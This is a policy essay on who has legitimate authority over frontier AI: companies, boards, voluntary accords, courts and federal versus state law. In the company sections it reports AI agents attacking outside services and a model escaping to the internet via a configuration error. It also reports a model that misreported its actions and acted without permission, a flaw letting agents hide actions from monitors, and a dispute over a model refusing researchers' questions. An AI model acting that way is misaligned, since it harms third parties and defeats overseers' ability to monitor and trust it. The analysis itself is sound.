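Even so, the case for deferring to experts gets stronger as the possible errors get worse. A legislator who ignores a credible warning of mass deaths because it is inconvenient is negligent, even if the voters gave her the right to decide. Estlund himself argues that a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash has authority over the passengers whether they accept it or not, and that those who refuse to help her save the injured act wrongly. But her situation differs from a dispute over how to develop AI during the next ten years, because her competence is plain and nobody has time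 for a vote.

In most cases, delegation is a better approach. Many legislatures let central banks set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election even if inflation follows. The bankers' right to decide comes from the legislature, which defines their task, questions them in public and can see whether inflation is near its target. Similarly, a legislature could let an expert agency delay the release of an AI model for a few weeks, while keeping the power to overrule it. A mistaken delay can do harm, but it is temporary, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

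Delegation works less well if legislators can't judge the experts' performance. They can look up the inflation rate, but there is no comparable figure for how dangerous a model is. An expert agency for AI would therefore need outside reviewers to check its work.

### The duty to explain

Lazar argues that power should serve good ends, follow proper rules and be held by people with the right to use it. He uses "legitimacy" only for following proper rules, which is narrower than the usual meaning. These three standards become more demanding as the stakes rise, and they apply to companies as well as states when a company makes and enforces the rules that others live by. He holds that the right to govern must come from democratic authorisation, and that competence alone does not give anyone that right.

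Lazar derives a duty to explain from this. Suppose a town has a computer pick 100 residents at random as litter wardens, tells only those chosen and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper and says she is a warden. He argues that she has no authority over you, because neither of you can establish that the town appointed her. People who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to work out whether they are using their power properly. They owe this to the whole political community as well as to the person a decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision separately if they can explain the system that makes the decisions.

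Openness could conflict with safety, since publishing the details of a biological weapons test might help an attacker. But citizens can judge whether a regulator used its power properly without seeing those details. They need to know who made the decision, what rules applied and whether anyone independent checked the result.

### The people a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments, whose decisions can affect many people who have no vote. If a town dumps its waste in a river, it seems wrong that the people downstream get no vote on it.

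Frontier AI strains national authority in the same way. A developer in California can release a model that people in Kenya are using within minutes. Congress answers to American voters, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Rost cites some researchers who go further and argue that nobody may build a superintelligent AI without humanity's explicit consent.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is unworkable if taken literally. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what the voters will choose, which depends on who gets to vote. Giving a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect would let nearly everyone vote on nearly everything. One alternative is to give a say only to people whom a law binds. But California's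 SB 53 binds no one in Kenya, so a Kenyan would get no say in it, even if she faced as much risk from a badly controlled model as a Californian did.

The principle is more convincing as a claim to be heard. A government that decides for its own citizens can still find out how its decision would affect people abroad, hear their objections and explain its response. It would have to include people who would be harmed by caution, such as patients waiting for a drug.

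An international body might represent more of the people affected, but no world electorate exists to authorise it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for such bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought the consent of states was not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice but to join. They required the continuing consent of democratic states. At a minimum, the body must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that realistic alternatives would not, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It must release enough information for outsiders to challenge it.

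One could object that this gives people in undemocratic countries very little voice, since their governments' consent counts for less and nobody else officially speaks for them. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that every global institution might fail stricter standards, and that rejecting them all would deprive those same people of the benefits. Their standards would help anyone designing a world regulator for frontier AI, but a new regulator would have no record, so at first it could only promise to meet some of the standards.

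### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't vote, consent or object, yet today's decisions will bind them. They will have to live with any dangerous model that nobody can recall, and with the effects of any medical treatment delayed because a government was too cautious. Today's decisions also influence who is born. As the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), this makes it hard to say that a bad policy harms someone who would never have existed without it.

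A law that lasts binds people who had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could govern itself. As a sunset clause for AI laws, 19 years would be unusually long, and a deadlocked legislature could still let a vital protection lapse.

A government could also appoint someone to speak for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot overrule them. A commissioner can only guess what people in 2100 will want. They will probably want to be able to correct our mistakes, so decisions that let them do so have a better claim to bind them.

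### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns ideas from political theory and AI safety into six tests of how people govern AI:

- Legitimacy: the people in charge give public reasons that those subject to their decisions could reasonably accept.
- Accountability: an independent body can get information, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: someone outside can correct or stop the system.
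- Non-domination: people can effectively challenge decisions that affect them. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a master who could interfere at will dominates his servant even if he never does.
- Subsidiarity: decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them effectively.
- Resilience: the arrangement still works if part of it fails.

In the companion paper on cognitive comparability, Rost illustrated each test with one existing institution. For subsidiarity, he used a procedure that lets national parliaments object when the EU takes on something member states could do themselves. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposed law on strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the Council did not support it.

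He then applied all six tests to five ways of governing AI and, for comparison, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Test | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
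| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

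Medical AI did best of the five because the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device and can approve its maker's planned changes in advance. The UK institute tests frontier models but can't make a company submit one or block its release. Legitimacy and non-domination were the most consistently weak. Rost suggests that both get harder to achieve as people become less able to follow what AI does, whereas an official can order a shutdown without understanding the model. He admits that he can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that the most capable models happen to be governed by the weakest institutions.

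Some of Rost's ratings are questionable. The corrigibility test requires that outsiders be able to stop the system, yet he rates the voluntary commitments above the UK institute on it because companies can correct themselves. He concedes that rating the commitments "failing" on this test would also be defensible. He fails them on legitimacy because no democratic body authorised them, but he rates the AI Act only "strained" even though he calls it the most democratically authorised AI law in the world. He objects to how lawmakers explain the Act's risk categories and leave the details to standards bodies, so he seems to be using "legitimacy" to mean two different things.

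The framework is new and largely untested. Rost designed it and made all the ratings himself, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for independent raters to check. Until they do, his six tests are more useful as a list of things to look for than for ranking institutions.

### Four tests for any claimant

A reader can examine anyone who claims the right to decide about frontier AI with four shorter tests.

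1. Who authorised it? There should be a chain of decisions leading back to the people it governs. That they put up with it is not enough.
2. Who can remove or correct it? Someone outside must be able to do so in practice, and soon enough to matter.
3. Is it competent? Outsiders need some way to check.
4. Are the people it affects heard? They do not need a veto, but they need a chance to object before the decision, and an answer.

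The table applies them to three institutions from outside AI and to an invented panel of scientists.

| Claimant | Who authorised it | Who can remove or correct it | Competent? | Are those affected heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator in the Roman Republic | The Senate | Nobody, but the term ended within six months | Often, in a military crisis | Not necessarily |
| A central bank | The legislature | The legislature, by changing the law | Anyone can compare inflation with the target | Mostly through their representatives |
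| The IAEA | Member states, by treaty | Member states acting together | Yes, at measuring nuclear material | States without nuclear weapons have little say over enforcement |
| Scientists who appoint themselves to approve AI models | Nobody | Nobody | Yes | Only if the scientists choose to listen |

The scientists pass only the test of competence, and more study would not help them pass the others. Cincinnatus, the best-known Roman dictator, won his war in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days, but Rome relied on his character, because nobody could have made him leave early.

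The accounts of legitimacy disagree about which test matters most, so it would be a mistake to simply count how many tests an institution passes. Raz's account puts competence first, so a parliament that understood nothing about AI would have little authority over developers. On the democratic account, the same parliament would still have the right to decide, and even to decide badly within limits, though it would be foolish not to take advice. A well-informed parliament whose voters can remove it passes the first three tests at home, but it may still fail the fourth for people in other countries affected by its decisions.

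## By what right do AI companies decide?

AI companies now make most of the decisions about frontier models, including what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. Laws such as California's SB 53 make large developers publish their safety frameworks, but no US law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 also hit four other services. OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a partial pause that affected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward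 a model for completing tasks well.

| Decision | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, announced 18 August | Monitoring and security had to catch up with the models | OpenAI reported the pause after it had ended |
| Hold on the largest planned training run, announced the same day | OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended | Restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) |
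| Pause in training the most capable models, from 20 September | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, confirmed 28 September | The model fell short of the company's safety standard | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly within its limits may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI decided for everyone how much disobedience to accept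 in return for persistence, which is partly a value judgement.

Nobody outside the company had to approve any of these decisions. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from training one in California. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that decisions inside the company "may be reviewed" with an advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear whether either body examined these decisions.

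The public also found out late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose it until 23 October. Anyone who thought the new safeguards were too weak could object only after they had been in use for three weeks.

### What a company can claim

An AI company paid for the computers and employed the people who built its model, and the owner of a product can normally choose not to sell it. This is a good argument for a right to withhold a model. It is a weaker argument for a right to release one, because owning something does not entitle anyone to harm others with it, as when a factory poisons a river.

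Freedom to refuse also supports the companies' right to decide. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous should not have to finish building it, and neither should a company. But refusing can affect other people. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much popular web software relies on. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released a corrected version. A company whose models find many such flaws could decide whose software gets repaired first.

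Companies also know more about their models than anyone else does, but their knowledge has gaps. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

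The case for leaving decisions to companies is stronger when time is short. Under OpenAI's new system, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. No legislature could respond that fast, but a law could specify when a company must stop and leave its staff to carry this out. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason to let companies apply the rules than to let them write them.

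The main argument against letting AI companies decide is that the people at risk never gave them that authority. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such activity can affect an organisation that has never been an OpenAI customer and so cannot protest by taking its business elsewhere.

Companies also have a financial reason to take risks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could spend that money on something else. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it did not expect its rivals to pause too.

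OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that AI companies don't always put profit first. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, where OpenAI has often presented new products. But the sacrifice was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already available and a spokesperson said that other models would follow soon, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports.

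Company decisions do poorly on most of the four tests for anyone who claims the right to decide. OpenAI's directors and shareholders authorised its managers, but they do not represent the people who might be harmed. Legislatures have left companies free to build AI. That makes the companies' conduct legal, but it does not give them the right to make binding decisions for others, any more than running a legal business gives its owner the right to govern the neighbours. Outsiders can usually correct a company only by suing it after the harm. Companies have real but uneven competence, and outsiders can check only what companies let them see. People who are not customers have no formal way to object before a release.

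A decision to pause needs less justification than a decision to release, because it is easier to reverse.

### The boards behind the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a body to protect their public missions from commercial pressure.

Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and Anthropic designed this right to grow in stages until it covered a majority of the board. The trustees cannot block a model, but a board they had elected could overrule or replace the chief executive. They have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but do not appear to have used this power to stop a release.

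Before February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, but this gave the trustees no veto over the decision to drop the pause pledge. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust can therefore resist pressure from a few impatient investors, but perhaps not from nearly all investors.

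The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further safeguards. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, and on safety matters the company's directors must consider only its mission. The foundation therefore has more direct power than the Anthropic trust. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves.

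OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered the 2026 pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have influenced these decisions privately, or managers may have acted before it needed to. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge how well the committee works as a check.

The nonprofit used its greatest power once, under the old structure. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Several of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The directors had a clear legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors.

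### What company leaders have asked for

Some people in the industry want to slow down together. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

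An evaluator inside a company can see unreleased models and internal systems, where much of the danger now arises. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The groups said they had not verified this, The Straits Times reports.

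Embedded evaluators would help outsiders check a company's competence, but they would not by themselves change who decides. A company that admits them voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. The evaluators would have more power if a law guaranteed their access and let them report to a regulator.

Amodei's second step raises a different problem. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on how fast to develop a product, with good reason, because the companies may be protecting their profits rather than the public. Coordination would remove some of the commercial pressure on each company, but it would also let a few executives decide together how fast everyone else gets a technology, with even less competition to restrain them. The companies would need a government's permission, and a government that gave it would have to supervise them.

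OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a "safety case", a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is writing its own framework for safety cases, and if no outsider has to approve them, the company will still be judging its own work.

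### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the reports.

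The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, and no federal agency supervises compliance or can penalise a company that breaks it, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The signatories did not settle who the auditors would be or what they should test. The same uncertainty delayed New York City's audits of hiring software, which is easier to audit than a frontier model.

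Officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should aim to have met. None of these dates had passed in early December, so the accord had produced little that anyone could check.

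According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a separate government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October. If its report led to legislation, the accord could serve as a trial of audits that Congress later made compulsory. The companies could also use the accord to argue that no law is needed.

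An elected president took part in the accord, so it has a better claim to public authority than a company's own policy. But he gave the public no rights under it, so nobody could go to court to enforce the accord if a company ignored its auditor.

### When a company refuses a government

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is harder to judge, because a company refused something that an elected government wanted. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department wanted to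 use the models for all lawful purposes.

The talks failed. On 3 March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, so it could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

The government can argue that voters choose the people responsible for national defence but did not elect Anthropic. If a supplier can rule out a lawful operation, it gains a say in military policy. The department also worried that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

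Anthropic can answer that it declined to supply its own model for two uses and was not trying to stop the military from building autonomous weapons or buying another company's model. Amodei argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that no human controls, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about a person. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out the surveillance he feared.

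Refusing to sell something is different from governing the customer. If the department had only ended the contract, each side would have used an ordinary freedom. The designation went further by also limiting what other companies could use in their work for the department. But a government that depends on a model may find it hard to replace at short notice, and the company's refusal would then look much more like a veto.

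Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got different results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent required? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
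| Was Anthropic punished for its public advocacy? | Yes, unconstitutionally | No, the cause was its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are compatible on most points because the statutes are worded differently. They conflict more directly on why the government acted, although both courts had the same basic facts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court also found that the department had skipped procedures the law requires before such an exclusion, but treated this as harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

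The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any developer could be a risk, because every developer trains its own models.

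By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, but the designation it upheld remained in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations. That would weaken a company's freedom to refuse, which is one of its better claims to the right to decide.

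Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government has a better claim than AI companies to decide this because voters can remove it, but that claim is strongest when Congress has debated the use and passed a law. A contract clause or a cabinet secretary's order is a poor substitute for such a law. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal to allow these uses leaves the question open.

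### Regulatory capture

A company has less need to refuse a government if it can influence what the government decides. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad law that companies had nothing to do with is not capture, and neither is a good law that they helped to write.

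In the best-known form of regulatory capture, large companies ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep out smaller competitors. Capture can also lead to rules that are too weak, or to no rules. It can happen without bribery, because officials may know so little about a technology that they have to rely on the companies that make it. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly and a few firms hold most of the knowledge and resources.

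Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out how this might work in the United States. They spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

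| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information: choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status: officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

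One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they knew far more than anyone else in the room. Others pointed out that a company's voluntary safety policy can become the model for later regulation. Something close to this happened with safety frameworks. Starting that way may have been sensible, and the researchers note that self-regulation can do good, but it also let companies draft the first version of their own obligations.

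Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

The interviewees were a small group, chosen partly through personal referrals, and they gave their impressions before any American state had passed a law on frontier models. The counts show how many of them thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about which outcomes would go against the public interest. For example, someone who thinks the EU's high-risk duties are too heavy would see their postponement as a correction, while someone who thinks they are necessary might call it capture.

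Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They examined 100 news articles about the final talks on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. But that argument is sometimes true, and making it openly does not by itself amount to capture. The study is better evidence of how often industry's arguments appear in the news than of how often they change the law.

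There is also evidence that one suspected form of company influence matters less than people feared: burying a proposed regulation in technical material when a US agency invites public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

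The finding covers only what commenters cited in their own text, because the researchers left out any reports attached to a comment. It also doesn't cover what companies told officials in private, and lobbying and meetings came second on the interviewees' list. A company with good access to officials may have less need to cite sources in its public comments.

Some writers argue against a central AI regulator because it could be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument and adds that AI companies are not the only ones who might capture it. Lawyers, universities and media companies may all want to restrict a technology that threatens their income.

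Regulatory capture is still a weak argument for leaving decisions to the companies. A company might persuade a regulator to let it release a dangerous model, but it could release the same model anyway if there were no regulator. Capture is worse than having no regulator when it produces a rule that shuts out smaller competitors, because a company cannot impose such a rule without the government's help.

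## Which government should decide?

A frontier developer in San Francisco has to obey California's SB 53 and any AI law that Congress passes. If it offers its models in Europe, it also has to obey the EU's AI Act. Someone who is sure that governments, not companies, should set the rules for frontier AI still has to decide which government should set them. In the United States, Congress, the president and the states have been fighting over this since 2025.

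### The states against Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Later that year Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in early December for lack of support.

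President Trump then acted alone, with an order on 11 December 2025 that set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An order can put pressure on a state but cannot void its laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute. It wanted Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", and it opposed a new federal regulator for AI (Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026)). Six Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order (Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026)).

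Federal pressure alone may sometimes be enough to stop a state law. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, proposed a state law that would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling the bill "unfixable". The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

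The argument returned to Congress on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed displacing state laws in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

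In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues give their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws and allow corrective orders. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

| Proposal | State rules that would give way | Outside checks on developers |
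|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Most AI laws | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Assessments of large developers twice a year, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | A yearly audit of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest |
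| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules that protect people less than the federal law | Adds audits of work on AI that helps build better AI |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that the June draft's audits and preemption would both have ended after three years. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so the state laws could have applied again if Congress had let both provisions expire. The official summary of the July bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)) gives no end date for its bar on state rules.

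On the day Trahan published her revision, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

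None of these proposals was law in early December. The FRONTIER Act had not left committee, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to start again. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Even with the new majorities and every Democrat in favour, an AI bill would need the votes of four Republican senators to pass, and of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Keith reports that at a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

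### One audit under a floor and under a ceiling

A federal floor sets the least that developers must do and lets states demand more. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more.

For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each large developer to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Suppose Congress passed this requirement and California then passed a different one.

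| California requires | If the federal law is a floor | If the federal law is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| An audit every two years | Yearly audits | Yearly audits |
| An audit every six months | Audits every six months | Yearly audits |
| A yearly audit by an auditor the state chooses | Depends on whether this counts as stricter | A yearly audit by an auditor the company chooses |

The last case is hard to decide because an auditor chosen by the state depends less on the company's goodwill but may know less about its models. If Congress named nobody to settle such questions, federal judges would probably do it whenever a company sued. Congress could give the job to the Commerce Department, but a president who disliked state AI laws could then rely on his appointees to judge those laws weaker.

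The July bill was a ceiling in the areas it covered. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations". The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" left some doubt about whether the clause applied to laws already in force.

Butler wants Congress to find the strongest protections among the states and match them. If it did, a federal floor and a federal ceiling would at first require the same things. They would differ later, when a state learned of a new danger and wanted to go further, because only a floor would allow it.

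### What one national rule would gain and lose

Developers sell the same model in every state, so making them follow fifty sets of rules seems wasteful. When Trahan introduced the July bill, she promised them "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points out that some online safety rules require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

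The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. He estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if it is right, it covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging audit requirements for a handful of frontier developers.

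For those developers, state laws still differ little. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a company can use one safety framework in all three states. The rules may diverge, though. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress.

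Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy". The phrase comes from a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". A state that tries out a new rule for hiring software poses little risk to the rest of the country, because a bad rule mostly hurts people who live or work there. But if California's law misses a dangerous frontier model, people in Ohio are in as much danger as Californians.

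States can still test whether a rule is workable. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, they should show whether there are enough competent auditors, what they charge and what they find, though a year without a disaster won't show that the audits prevented one. Congress would learn much less by imposing a national duty first.

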